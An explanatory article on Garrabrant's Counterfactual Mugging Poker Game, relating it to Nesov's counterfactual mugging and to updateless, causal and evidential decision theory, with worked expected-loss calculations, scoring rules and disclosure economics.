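# Garrabrant's Counterfactual Mugging Poker Game

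## Counterfactual mugging, the 2009 problem behind the game

Scott Garrabrant's *Counterfactual Mugging Poker Game* (2018) is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how someone with given beliefs and goals ought to choose. One player draws a card and decides whether to show it, and the other then estimates how likely it is to be high. Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, posted the game on the forum LessWrong and its sister site, the Alignment Forum. He presented it as a version of an older puzzle, counterfactual mugging, without its all-knowing stranger.

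### Omega's offer

In *Counterfactual Mugging*, Vladimir Nesov (2009) imagines a visit from Omega, a stock character in such puzzles who predicts people's choices and never lies. Omega has tossed a fair coin. It came up tails, so Omega asks the agent (whoever has to choose) for $100. Had it come up heads, Omega would have given her $10,000, but only if she is someone who would pay the $100 on tails. Omega can predict this even if the coin lands heads and she is never asked. The question is whether she should pay, given that her answer has no other consequences.

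| Policy | Heads | Tails | Value before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay on tails | +$10,000 | −$100 | +$4,950 |
| Refuse on tails | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Before the toss, each side of the coin has a probability of one half, so an agent that would pay can expect ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950, and an agent that would refuse can expect nothing. After the coin lands tails, the agent can no longer win the $10,000 and is choosing between losing $100 and losing nothing.

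Nesov rules out the easy reasons to pay. If the agent had known of the deal in advance, she could have signed a contract with a third party to forfeit $1,000 if she ever turned Omega down, and handing over $100 would then be cheaper even on tails. But she first hears of the deal after the coin has landed. Omega will never come back, so paying now cannot earn her a useful reputation. A postscript addresses the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, under which a quantum coin lands both ways in different branches of reality. Nesov's coin is deterministic and lands tails in practically all branches, so there is no other version of the agent collecting the $10,000.

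A *policy* is a plan that specifies what to do for each thing one might observe. The agent has nothing to decide if the coin lands heads, so she has only the two policies in the table. She reasons in an *updateless* way if she chooses the policy that looked best before the observation and follows it afterwards, which here means paying. She reasons in an *updateful* way if she chooses the act that looks best given what she has observed, which here means keeping her $100. *Commitment* means binding oneself to a policy before the observation, in a way the other party can rely on. The $1,000 contract would be a commitment. An updateless agent pays without having signed a contract, and Omega doesn't need one because it can predict what she will do.

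### The verdicts

A causal decision theorist picks the act with the best effects, while an evidential decision theorist picks the act she would be most glad to learn she had chosen. They disagree about Newcomb's problem, in which an agent can take a closed box alone or take both the box and a visible $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the box if and only if it expected the agent to take the box alone. The causal theorist takes both, since her choice cannot change what is in the box. The evidential theorist takes only the box, because doing so is excellent evidence that the million is inside.

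Causal and evidential decision theorists both refuse to pay in counterfactual mugging, because both score acts given what they have observed. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) gives the causal theorist's score for an act d as E[U | do(D = d), Obs], the utility she should expect if something from outside set her decision D to d, given her observations. The evidential theorist's score is E[U | D = d, Obs], which treats the act as one more piece of evidence. When the observation is tails, both scores are −$100 for paying and $0 for refusing, because on tails Omega hands out nothing, whatever it has predicted. The evidential theorist's usual advantage is that her act is good news about a prediction, but on tails the prediction doesn't affect her payoff.

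A causal theorist has one way to justify paying. Suppose Omega predicts her choice by simulating her. On heads, the simulated agent then hears the same request for $100. If she cannot tell whether she is that simulation, she has an ordinary causal reason to pay, since her payment may bring the original the $10,000. This works only if she cares about the original's money and Omega predicts by simulation, and Nesov's problem requires neither.

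Under updateless decision theory, by contrast, the agent gives Omega the $100. The theory grew out of Wei Dai's 2009 post *Towards a New Decision Theory*, which treats the agent as a program S and the world as a larger program that calls S. Dai's first worked example is counterfactual mugging. (Dai has Omega ask on heads, but this report keeps Nesov's labels.) The world program runs once for each side of the coin. On tails, the agent's balance falls by $100 if S, given the input "tails", returns "give $100". On heads, the balance rises by $10,000 if Omega predicts that S would have returned "give $100" on tails. The agent picks the output for S that maximises the average of the two final balances.

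Those weights never change to 0 and 1. When the agent learns that the coin landed tails, she learns which line of her plan she is filling in, but the heads run still counts for half of the total. *Another attempt to explain UDT* (2010) makes the same argument, saying that the decision affects both the heads universe and the tails universe, that the two have equal weight, and that paying wins more across the pair.

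This works even if Omega is fallible. Dai requires only that choosing to pay make a prediction of payment sufficiently more likely. With Nesov's amounts, paying has an expected cost of ½ × $100 and an expected gain of ½ × $10,000 multiplied by the increase in the chance that Omega predicts payment. The two are equal when that increase is one percentage point, so a predictor only slightly better than a guesser is enough, at least for an agent who values each dollar equally.

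MacDermott and colleagues show that an agent who chooses whole policies instead of single acts will still refuse to pay Omega unless she also disregards her observation of the coin. If she ranks policies while taking "tails" as given, the paying policy gets −$100 and the refusing one gets $0, so she refuses, as agents who choose single acts do. Their classification also separates this question from the dispute over Newcomb's problem. Causal and evidential decision theory both have updateless versions, and by the same arithmetic both versions would pay Omega. A person's view of Newcomb's problem therefore settles very little about what she should do here.

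### Why a refuser would want to change

If an agent who would refuse to pay learns about the deal the day before Omega tosses the coin, then by her own standards she should accept a treatment that would turn her into someone who pays. She should be willing to spend up to $4,950 on it. A causal decision theorist would accept because the treatment causes Omega to predict that she will pay, and an evidential decision theorist would accept because taking it is strong evidence that Omega will predict this.

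In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) use cases like this to criticize causal decision theory. They argue that, by the theory's own standards, an agent who follows it should stop using it for future dilemmas of this type as soon as she can, and they decline to call a procedure rational if it fails to endorse itself. Treatments and contracts also cost money and require foresight. An agent who acts as she would have wanted to commit herself to act gets the same benefit without the expense or the foresight. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) describe updateless decision theory as doing "whatever your earlier self would have committed to do".

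A commenter on Nesov's post put the argument in more everyday terms. Suppose the coin lands heads and Omega apologises to the agent, explaining that it would have given her $10,000 but predicted that she would have refused to pay on tails. She would certainly wish she had been someone who pays. Before the toss, she has an even chance of ending up in that conversation, so she should already want to be someone who pays, and she can't be that while planning to refuse if the coin lands tails.

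In a comment on *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game*, a reader points out that an agent who doesn't know Omega's offer is coming still has an incentive to adopt a broad policy of paying in situations of this kind, and should expect to end up with less without one. The comment answers a worry that if paying in a truly one-shot mugging is costly, selection will weed out the agents who do it. Whether that happens seems to depend on when selection occurs. If Omega visits each member of a large population once, half see heads, and the payers as a group finish far ahead. The refusers look fitter only among those who saw tails.

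One weakness of the argument is that it relies on what the agent believed beforehand. Another commenter invented No-mega, an equally honest being who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. Let p be the chance of meeting No-mega and 1 − p the chance of meeting Omega. With Nesov's sums, being a payer is worth $4,950 × (1 − p) and being a refuser is worth $10,000 × p, so refusing is better once p exceeds about 0.33. Although No-mega is contrived, an updateless agent is not supposed to dismiss it just because she sees only Omega in Nesov's story. She needs a prior view of how likely each visitor was, and most people have never formed one. Demski and Garrabrant concede the general difficulty that the theory makes sense only if the earlier self can foresee every situation that might arise.

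The other weak point is the step from "she would have committed" to "she should pay although she did not". Yudkowsky and Soares argue for this step most persuasively with a story borrowed from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A driver who can detect lies with 99% accuracy finds an agent dying in the desert and will take her to town only if she will pay $1,000 on arrival. Causal and evidential theorists would see no reason to pay once safe in town, so they cannot honestly promise to. The driver leaves them behind, while agents who would pay tend to live.

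But the hitchhiker who pays in town is alive because she is a payer, while the agent who pays Omega on tails has received nothing and never will. The agent would have profited from being a payer only if the coin had landed heads. "Payers do better" is true of her only as an average over two outcomes, one of which she knows did not happen. Someone could consistently pay the driver and refuse Omega.

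### The coin has landed

The case for refusing is strongest here, and Nesov states it about as well as any opponent of paying has. From the agent's point of view, paying achieves nothing good. The $4,950 was the expected value of the gamble before the coin was tossed. When a defender of paying appealed to the equal chances of the two outcomes, a commenter objected that the chances are no longer equal, since Omega has already tossed the coin and the agent knows she lost. Paying also can't improve her odds in the future, because there is no second toss.

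A refuser can grant almost everything in the previous argument. She agrees that she would have signed the contract and taken the treatment, but she did neither and sees no reason to behave as if she had. Yudkowsky and Soares report that some causal decision theorists, including James Joyce, hold this view. They think it is rational to bind oneself beforehand and rational to act otherwise if one has not, and they do not consider the inconsistency over time a defect. The refuser also agrees that on heads her attitude would have cost her $10,000, but she denies that this bears on what to do now, so repeating the point does not answer her.

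Anyone who pays has to give up a principle called dominance, which rules out an act if some alternative is sometimes better and never worse, holding the rest of the world fixed. Once the coin has landed tails and Omega has made its prediction, refusing leaves one $100 better off than paying. *A Trilemma Regarding Newcomblike Problems* argues for giving up dominance, because an act that is certain to leave one worse off can still be rational as part of a plan that was advantageous to adopt.

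Readers of Nesov's post tested how far they would follow such a plan by raising the stakes. In one version, Omega would have explained how to build a safe artificial intelligence if the coin had fallen the other way, and now asks the agent to murder fifteen people. Many people who would pay $100 will balk at this. *A Trilemma* dismisses a similar escalation by the philosopher William MacAskill, arguing that more extreme outcomes add nothing to the principle, which seems logically right. But the escalation does suggest that some people are willing to pay Omega in good part because $100 is a small sum.

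### Suspicion of Omega

Many people never weigh these arguments because they do not believe the story. In the comments on Nesov's post, one reader claimed to be Omega, said the coin had come up tails, and asked everyone for $100. Somebody replied, "I don't believe you." Another commenter pointed out that a person who finds herself talking to such a being is more likely to have gone mad. Both reactions are sensible, since a swindler would also describe a coin toss that nobody could verify and then ask for cash.

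Stipulating that Omega is honest formally removes the doubt, but it is hard to reason from a certainty one could never have. A commenter proposed a world in which Omega is a familiar part of life and has long kept promises of this kind. This makes Omega more credible but risks reintroducing repetition. Where such offers are common, even a causal theorist may pay because of how it could affect the next offer, unless Omega visits each person only once and nobody else is watching.

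Another reader tried to restate the problem without Omega. A neighbour, Bob, spends $100 of his own on a lottery ticket for you while you are out. Two tickets are left, one of them worth $10,000, and Bob picks the wrong one. Most people who answered thought you would owe him the $100. The story is believable because it leaves out the features that made Nesov's problem hard. Bob is a friend whom you will see again and whose favours you want to encourage, and he would have given you the prize whether or not you were willing to repay him.

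*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* attributes the difficulty to the predictor's role. Once a predictor acts on what someone would have done in circumstances that never arose, a problem about one person's choice starts to become a game between two players. The author compares this to the old question of whether to pay a blackmailer. On that view, it is reasonable to ask what Omega is trying to achieve.

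Garrabrant also writes that someone faced with the standard problem might reject the hypothetical and suspect that the predictor is "trying to trick you". In his card game, no stranger makes an odd offer. The second player only tries to guess the card correctly, and the first player creates the counterfactual mugging herself by wanting to be able to keep a secret.

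## The card game and the arithmetic of hiding a low card

### The rules

Player A draws a card that is High or Low with equal probability. She looks at it and may show it to player B. B then states a probability p that the card is High. A loses p² dollars whichever card she holds. B loses p² dollars if the card is Low and (1 − p)² dollars if it is High. Despite the game's name, there is no betting, and neither player's losses go to the other.

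A therefore wants B's estimate to be as low as possible, and otherwise doesn't care which card she has. She loses $1 if B is certain the card is High, 25¢ if he thinks High and Low are equally likely, and nothing if he is certain it is Low. She can't fake a Low card, so all she can do with a High one is keep it hidden.

Garrabrant asks what A should do when she has a Low card. If she shows it, she loses nothing, which is the best possible result. If she hides it, she loses 25¢, assuming B expects her to hide either card. But if she is a player who shows Low cards, B can infer that a hidden card is High, so she would have lost the full dollar had she drawn High.

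### Why B reports what he believes

This reasoning needs B's stated probability to be his real one. Let q be the probability B assigns to High after seeing whatever A has let him see. If he states p, his expected loss is

L(p) = q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p².

The derivative with respect to p is −2q(1 − p) + 2(1 − q)p = 2(p − q). It is negative when p is below q and positive when p is above q, so B loses least on average by stating p = q. His average loss can also be written as L(p) = (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The q(1 − q) term is the loss due to his uncertainty, which remains even if he is honest. Misreporting adds (p − q)², so if he believes 50% and says 70%, he loses an extra 4¢ on average.

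A *proper scoring rule* is a payment rule under which a forecaster does best by stating the probability she believes. B's loss is the oldest such rule, the Brier score. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025), Brier published it in 1950 and was the first to look for a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not exploit. The forecasting site Good Judgement Open still scores its users with it. Another site, Metaculus, uses a logarithmic score, which is also proper. Garrabrant could have given B that score without changing A's problem, because it would also keep B honest. The square in A's loss matters far more than the square in B's.

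### The other conditions

Garrabrant adds several conditions, mostly to remove everyday reasons for hiding or showing a card. The players play only once, so A can't hide a Low card to make herself harder to read in later rounds. They sit in separate rooms because hiding the card would be useless if B could read it from her face.

B is also very good at reasoning about A, so his estimate when he sees no card depends on what she would do with a Low card. This gives A a reason to hide one. If B always gave the same estimate when he saw no card, whatever sort of player A was, showing a Low card would save her money on Low deals and cost her nothing on High ones, so she should always do it.

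Finally, Garrabrant has to specify that B is not trying to make a deal with A, because both players could gain from one. Suppose A hides her card and B believes ½. If he says ½, each player expects to lose 25¢, or 50¢ between them. If he says ¼ instead, A loses only 6.25¢, while B's expected loss rises to 31.25¢. Their joint loss falls to 37.5¢, the lowest it can be while B's belief is ½. A gains 18.75¢ at a cost to B of 6.25¢, so a side payment of 12¢ from A to B, for example, would leave both better off. Two sensible players who could talk would want to bargain, and p would then no longer measure what B believes.

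### What each policy costs

Assume B has correctly worked out A's policy. If she never randomises, she has four to choose from.

| A's policy | Loss with Low | Loss with High | Expected loss in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never show | 25¢ | 25¢ | 25¢ |
| Show only Low | $0 | $1 | 50¢ |
| Show only High | $0 | $1 | 50¢ |
| Always show | $0 | $1 | 50¢ |

A loses the same amount on average with each of the last three strategies because B always ends up knowing the card. A player who shows only her Low cards gains nothing by hiding her High ones, and Demski and Garrabrant remark that she might as well show those too.

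The LessWrong wiki entry on counterfactual mugging gets this result backwards. It correctly explains that a player who shows Low cards would lose a dollar with a High one, but then concludes that "on average you'd be better if you always showed it". Always showing the card doubles the player's expected loss, so the writer may have meant "never".

A could also compromise by showing Low cards only some of the time. Suppose she shows a Low card with probability r and never shows a High one. B sees no card on all the High deals and on a fraction 1 − r of the Low ones, so the chance that he sees no card is ½ + ½(1 − r) = (2 − r)/2. High deals account for ½ of that, so his belief in High on seeing no card is

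½ ÷ (2 − r)/2 = 1/(2 − r).

A loses the square of this when she shows nothing, and otherwise loses nothing. Her expected loss is therefore

(2 − r)/2 × 1/(2 − r)² = 1/(2(2 − r)).

Player A's expected loss rises steadily with r, from 25¢ at r = 0 to 33¢ at r = ½ and 50¢ at r = 1.

Even on Low deals, A saves almost nothing by occasionally showing her card. If she shows one Low card in ten, B's estimate of the chance that a hidden card is High rises from 50% to about 53%. Her average loss on Low deals falls only from 25¢ to about 24.9¢, because she loses more on each of the nine hidden cards, which nearly cancels the saving on the tenth. Her loss on High deals rises to 27.7¢.

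### Why leaking information costs A money

These results follow because B's belief in High must average ½ over all the deals, whatever policy A follows. That was the probability before he learned anything. With r = ½, for example, he sees a Low card a quarter of the time and gives High a probability of 0, and he sees no card three quarters of the time and gives it ⅔, which averages ½.

Yudkowsky (2007), in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, derives the rule from the definition of conditional probability. He illustrates it with a 1631 account of witch trials by Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches. If the accused fled, that was taken as proof of her guilt, and if she stayed, the devil was said to have prevented her escape. A rational judge can't count both against her. For the same reason, if seeing a Low card would lower B's estimate, not seeing one has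 to raise it.

Since B reports his belief q, A's expected loss is the average of q². The average of a squared quantity is the square of its average plus its variance, which measures how widely it spreads around that average. B's belief averages ½, so

A's expected loss = ¼ + Var(q).

A can't change the first term. The second is zero if B learns nothing and reaches its maximum of ¼ if he always learns the card. These two cases give the 25¢ and 50¢ in the table, and partial information gives an amount between them.

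An honest B expects to lose q(1 − q), which averages ¼ − Var(q). The variance cancels when the two players' average losses are added, so the total is 50¢ under every policy. Each cent A saves by hiding information from B is therefore a cent that B loses. The pair can reduce the total only if B misreports, as in the side deal above.

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) proves a general form of this result. A sender decides what information will reach a receiver, who updates rationally and then acts. The sender does best to disclose nothing if her payoff is concave in the receiver's belief, meaning that she prefers a middling belief for certain to an even gamble between a higher and a lower one. If her payoff is convex, that preference is reversed and she does best to disclose everything. A's payoff is −q², which is concave. The theorem covers any signal, including hints and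 partly reliable tests of the card, so A couldn't beat silence even if the rules gave her more options than showing or hiding. However, the theorem assumes that the sender commits to her signal before she learns anything, and Garrabrant's A has already looked at her card.

### How much depends on the squared loss

Garrabrant considers only a loss of p². The comparisons below with other losses were calculated for this reference. B's scoring rule stays the same in all of them, so he still reports honestly.

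| A's loss | Never show | Show Low half the time | Always show Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| p² | 25¢ | 33¢ | 50¢ |
| p | 50¢ | 50¢ | 50¢ |
| √p | 71¢ | 61¢ | 50¢ |

If A loses p dollars, her expected loss is B's average belief, which is ½ whatever she does, so secrecy gains her nothing in advance. If she loses √p dollars, she is better off showing Low cards, and never showing is the worst policy in the table.

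The three versions of the game differ in which rise in B's estimate costs A more. In all of them, A loses nothing when B is certain of Low and $1 when he is certain of High. Under the squared loss, a rise from 0 to ½ costs her 25¢ and a rise from ½ to 1 costs another 75¢. A policy of hiding a Low card causes the first rise when she holds Low and prevents the second when she holds High, so she gives up 25¢ on one card to save 75¢ on the other. With a loss of p, she gives up 50¢ to save 50¢. With a loss of √p, she gives up 71¢ to save 29¢, and no sensible planner, updateless or not, would want that policy.

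Under some loss functions, the best policy is to leak only part of the information. Kamenica and Gentzkow's main example is a prosecutor facing a judge who convicts whenever guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Only 30% of defendants are guilty, so with no evidence the judge never convicts. With a perfect investigation, she convicts the guilty 30%. But if the prosecutor designs an investigation that incriminates all of the guilty and three sevenths of the innocent, the judge rationally convicts 60% of defendants.

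A similar trick works in the card game if A loses $1 whenever B's estimate is 50% or more, and nothing otherwise. She loses $1 every time if she never shows her card, and an average of 50¢ if she shows only Low cards. She does far better by showing one High card in a hundred and no Low cards. B's estimate on seeing no card is then just below 50%, so she loses $1 only when she shows a High card, which averages half a cent per deal.

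So hiding Low cards helps A on average only if A loses more than twice as much when B is certain the card is High as when B thinks High and Low are equally likely. Under Garrabrant's squared loss, A loses four times as much.

### The counterfactual mugging inside the game

A Low card corresponds to tails in Nesov's problem, a High card to heads, and hiding the Low card to paying Omega. Hiding a Low card costs A 25¢, but the same policy means she loses 25¢ instead of $1 when she holds a High card. Before the deal, the policy of hiding is therefore worth ½ × 75¢ − ½ × 25¢ = 25¢ more than the policy of showing Low. The saving is only three times the cost, while Omega offered a hundred times the payment. Like the agent who saw tails, a player holding Low gets nothing in return for her loss, because the saving belongs to a deal that didn't happen.

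Unlike Nesov's agent on heads, a player holding a High card has a choice, but it is easy because showing the card costs her $1 and hiding it can't cost more.

The comparison between 25¢ and 50¢ appeared in *Decision Theory* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2018), which retold the game with players called Alice and Bob four and a half months after Garrabrant's post. The post gives only the quarter and the dollar. *Embedded Agency* included the passage the following year. *Decision Theory* uses the game to introduce *observation counterfactuals*, in which one imagines what the world would be like if one had observed different facts. Before that, it discusses action counterfactuals, in which one imagines the results of acting differently. A player with a low card who considers only her possible actions sees that showing it costs nothing and hiding it costs 25¢. She can find a reason to hide it only if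 she considers the card she didn't draw.

They write that Alice would want to "visibly commit to not reveal" before the game. The commitment must be visible because one that Bob knew nothing about would not affect his estimate. They also say that updateless decision theory "can keep secrets" in this game. Their worry about earlier selves who lack foresight hardly applies here, since Alice has only two cards to think about and knows the odds.

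Demski and Garrabrant also say that the game is equivalent to counterfactual mugging. This is true as long as B predicts A correctly, which the rules more or less guarantee. If he makes mistakes, the equivalence fails, because a wrong prediction can hurt A on Low deals too. Nesov's agent pays the same $100 on tails whatever Omega has predicted. But if B wrongly expects A to show Low cards, he will assume her hidden Low card is High, and she will lose $1 instead of 25¢.

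Suppose B identifies A's policy correctly with probability a and treats his guess as certain. If A always hides her card, she expects to lose 25¢ × a + $1 × (1 − a), whichever card she has. If she shows only Low cards, she loses nothing on Low deals. On High deals she loses $1 when he is right and 25¢ when he is wrong, so her expected loss is half of $1 × a + 25¢ × (1 − a). The two policies cost the same when a = 7/9, so hiding is better only if B is right more than about 78% of the time. If B allowed for his own errors, he would give less extreme estimates and the threshold would move, but the card game would still require a more accurate predictor than Nesov's version, where an Omega barely better than chance is enough.

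Garrabrant likes that the game takes the agency out of the predictor. The scoring rule explains everything B does, and A sees the card herself, so she doesn't have to trust anyone's report of a coin flip.

This answers the complaint that Omega might be running a swindle. The predictor is still unusual, because B must judge from another room, with no history to go on, what A would do with a Low card. But B only has to answer one yes-or-no question about another player, and has an obvious reason to try.

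## Whether to hide the card when the game is played once

A textbook game theorist would tell A to show her Low card. Hiding costs her 25¢ on average and showing costs her 50¢ if B's estimate changes whenever her policy does. But game theorists usually look for an *equilibrium*, in which each player correctly expects what the other will do and neither could gain by acting differently. When A checks whether she could gain, she treats B's estimate as fixed, because he is in another room and can't see her change her mind.

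### The equilibrium without commitment

Let h be the probability B gives to High when he sees no card. If A holds Low, she loses h² dollars by hiding it and nothing by showing it, so she shows it whenever h is above zero. But h can't be zero, because A would then hide every High card to lose nothing instead of $1, and an accurate B who saw no card would have to put High at ½ or more. A therefore shows every Low card, and B knows that any hidden card is High. A loses nothing on Low deals and $1 on High ones.

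Never showing the card fails this check, because if B expects that policy and says ½, a player with a Low card saves 25¢ by showing it.

One reader of Garrabrant's post suggested treating predictors in general as ordinary players who are penalized for wrong predictions, so that equilibrium reasoning could replace Omega's powers. In the card game's equilibrium, B does predict A perfectly, but he predicts that she will show a Low card, so the suggestion gives her no reason to hide it.

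Economists worked out the same logic for sellers. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, describes a monopolist who sells apples in closed boxes that hold up to 100. The seller may be vague about how many apples are in a box but can't lie. A buyer who hears "at least six apples" should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven". A buyer who hears nothing should conclude that the box is empty. Knowing this, the seller states the true number.

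In the general argument, a seller can always disclose his exact quality, so he will make a vaguer statement only if it earns him at least as much. But the buyer's offer reflects the average quality of all the sellers who would make that statement. Unless they are all equally good, the best of them is above that average and would earn more by disclosing his exact quality.

This is called *unravelling*, and the name makes more sense with a longer deck. Suppose A has a card numbered 1 to 10, wants B's estimate of it to be low, and B estimates the average of the cards she might be hiding. If she hides every card, he estimates 5.5, so she would rather show any card from 1 to 5. The hidden cards then average 8, so she would rather show a 6 or a 7 as well. That leaves 8, 9 and 10, which average 9, so she would rather show the 8. She would then rather show the 9 too, so a hidden card can only be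 a 10. Garrabrant's deck has two cards, so it unravels in one step.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, finds the same for a salesman who can withhold data about a product but can't misreport it. The buyer assumes that the salesman withholds only very unfavourable information, which Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism", so the salesman's best reply is to disclose everything. The result requires that communication cost nothing and that the buyer can tell when the salesman is withholding something. The card game meets both conditions, since A can show the card for free and B knows that A has looked at it.

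This is consistent with Kamenica and Gentzkow's work on Bayesian persuasion, because A does best to reveal nothing only if she commits to that before looking at her card. Without a commitment, she is in the position of Grossman's seller, though an updateless player would still hide the card.

A player who can't commit might prefer not to know her card. A commenter on Garrabrant's post proposed dealing it face down and asking how much A would pay not to look. If she would show any Low card she saw, she should pay up to 25¢, provided B knows she hasn't looked and she never shows a card she hasn't seen. Another commenter objected that the harm comes from B knowing that she has seen the card, and the arithmetic supports this. If she peeks while B thinks she hasn't, she can show Low cards and lose nothing, then hide High cards and lose 25¢, for an average loss of 12.5¢. If she doesn't look but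 B thinks she has, he takes every unshown card to be High and she loses $1 every time. An updateless player whom B understands has no reason to pay, because she would hide the card even if she had seen it.

### Later games with B

One commenter on Garrabrant's post said he would show a Low card if the game were truly unique, for instance if someone erased B's memory of it afterwards. He suspected that the real reason to hide the card is the effect on later games. Showing it changes what B believes about A, and perhaps what people close to B believe, so A may lose more the next time she draws High.

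A calculation made for this reference suggests how likely another game must be for hiding a Low card to make sense to a player who doesn't use updateless reasoning. Suppose that after each game there is a probability δ of another. B expects A to hide her cards until she shows a Low one, and from then on expects her to show every Low card. Showing one now saves A 25¢ but raises her average loss in each later game from 25¢ to 50¢. She can expect δ/(1 − δ) later games, so hiding is at least as good as showing if that number is at least one, which means δ is at least ½.

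B can revise his view of A after she hides a card, although the same commenter claimed he can't. A player who never shows hides her card every time, while one who shows Low cards hides it only half the time. If B first thought the two types equally likely, one hidden card should raise his probability that A never shows to two-thirds. So A can build a reputation for hiding her cards, though rather slowly.

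This seems a good explanation of why people hide harmless facts, but it doesn't answer Garrabrant's question, because A plays his game only once. Grossman also assumes that the seller has no long-term relationship with the buyer or with anyone the buyer talks to. He does this "to create the strongest case for nondisclosure", on the view that a seller who will never meet the buyer again has the most to gain by misleading him. In the card game, repetition instead strengthens the case for hiding the card, because A wants B to learn that her silence means nothing.

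Defenders of updateless reasoning can give the partial reply that an agent that learns how to reason from experience will have practised on many similar problems, so no game is entirely its first. But this only explains how A might have acquired a habit of hiding her card. If she knows that, unlike the earlier games, this one will not be followed by another, she can still ask whether the habit serves her here.

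### How well B has to predict

In a later discussion, a defender recommended the card game as a version of counterfactual mugging that would meet fewer objections, because A can reason about strategies with ordinary game theory. If her strategy were to show Low cards, B could always call High when she showed no card. Someone replied that in a single game she has no real reason to hide a Low card unless she thinks B is a pretty powerful predictor.

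The defender's reasoning applies to a player who announces her strategy before the deal, but in the equilibrium above, B's ability to call High doesn't stop A from showing Low. The reply raises the more practical question of how powerful a predictor B has to be.

A model made for this reference gives some figures. With probability a, B foresees A's policy. Otherwise he has no insight into her and gives High a fixed probability h whenever he sees no card. If A always hides, her expected loss in advance is

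a/4 + (1 − a)h².

If she shows only Low cards, she loses nothing on Low deals. On High deals she loses $1 when B foresees her policy and h² when he doesn't, so her expected loss is

½[a + (1 − a)h²].

Hiding is better when the first amount is smaller, which reduces to

a > 2h²/(1 + 2h²).

The threshold is ⅓ for h = ½ and ⅔ for h = 1.

| Chance that B foresees A's policy | Always hide, h = ½ | Show only Low, h = ½ | Always hide, h = 1 | Show only Low, h = 1 |
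|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25¢ | 12.5¢ | $1 | 50¢ |
| ⅓ | 25¢ | 25¢ | 75¢ | 50¢ |
| ⅔ | 25¢ | 37.5¢ | 50¢ | 50¢ |
| 1 | 25¢ | 50¢ | 25¢ | 50¢ |

If B is naive and by default reads nothing into silence, h is ½. If he has read Grossman, h is 1, because by default he expects people to show Low cards. A therefore needs B to have more insight in the second case for hiding to be worthwhile. Both thresholds are below the 78% that applied when a mistaken B attributed the opposite policy to her, because here his mistakes don't depend on what she does.

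The reply is right that B's skill matters, and fairly modest skill can be enough. But these figures are all averages over both cards. Once A has seen Low, she loses a/4 + (1 − a)h² by hiding and nothing by showing. This is true even when a = 1, so a perfect predictor gives her no more reason to hide at that point than a poor one does.

In Newcomb's problem, an agent's choice can at least be evidence that the money is in the box. Here, if A shows a Low card, B says 0 whatever he expected her to do, and she loses nothing. Hiding the card may be evidence that he expected her to hide it, but she would still lose at least 25¢.

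### A version in which paying always wins

Two readers independently proposed the *counterfactual prisoner's dilemma*, a variant of Nesov's problem that removes this obstacle. Omega tosses a coin and asks the agent for $100 whichever way it lands. Omega then gives her $10,000 if it predicts that she would have paid had the coin landed the other way.

| Policy | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Pay on both | +$9,900 | +$9,900 |
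| Pay only on heads | −$100 | +$10,000 |
| Pay only on tails | +$10,000 | −$100 |
| Never pay | $0 | $0 |

An agent who always pays ends up $9,900 richer however the coin lands, and one who never pays gets nothing. But an agent who sees tails, and treats what she would have done on heads as settled, saves $100 by refusing. She reasons the same way on heads, so she gets nothing in either case. The proposers took this as a counterexample to the rule that an agent should consider only possibilities consistent with what she knows.

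The example does seem to refute a careless use of that rule, but it is less clear that it supports paying in the original mugging. A critic pointed out that the agent can pay here purely for her own sake, without caring about the agent who saw heads. She knows that her decisions on heads and tails are likely to match, so paying on tails is a good sign that Omega predicted payment on heads and that she is about to receive $10,000. One of the proposers conceded much of this and suggested raising the price on tails to $200, so that she could no longer assume the two decisions would match. But an extra $100 gives her little reason to decide differently when $10,000 is at stake.

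The Low holder can't use this argument, because hiding her card leaves her 25¢ worse off than showing it, and no prediction by B makes up the difference. The defender who recommended the card game wasn't sure whether anyone could build a card version of the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma.

Another argument from the same discussion adds a bet that is meant to make paying the better choice in both outcomes. In the card game, suppose A can bet 50¢ at even odds, before the deal, that her card will be Low. Betting and always hiding then gains her 25¢ on a Low card and loses her 75¢ on a High one. If she doesn't bet and shows only Low cards, she breaks even on Low and loses $1 on High, so betting and hiding leaves her 25¢ better off either way.

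Someone objected that Nesov's agent doesn't hear about the offer until after the toss, and so has no chance to bet. A can know the rules of a card game before the deal, which makes the argument more natural here, but it still doesn't help her once she has the card. If she holds Low, she has already won the 50¢, and she keeps all of it if she shows the card and half if she doesn't.

### Judging the act or the policy

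People who accept these sums can still disagree about what A should do. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz says that Yudkowsky and Soares's functional decision theory, a close relative of the updateless theory, gives "insane recommendations" in several cases, including blackmail and a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. He also asks why its proponents evaluate an option by supposing a mathematical falsehood about what their algorithm outputs, when an agent could simply suppose that she is the kind of agent who chooses that option. In the card game, that simpler supposition wouldn't be enough to justify hiding, because if A takes her Low card as given, being the kind of player who hides it still costs her 25¢.

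The essay that compared Omega's offer to a blackmailer's demand answers such critics with a story about ransomware. An extortionist can encrypt a company's data and demand $100 for its return. A refusal would leave him worse off, so he first predicts whether the company will pay and leaves refusers alone. Once in a trillion trillion times he predicts wrongly, and a company that would never pay loses its data. Refusing looks crazy in that case, but the essay defends it as part of a policy that kept the company safe in all the others.

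On this view, the extortionist, like Omega, is another player making his best response. Critics judge the choice within the branch the agent is actually in, while defenders judge the policy. According to the essay, the word "rational" doesn't decide between them, and their disagreement is an old one in game theory about whether to honour a commitment that no longer benefits the agent who made it.

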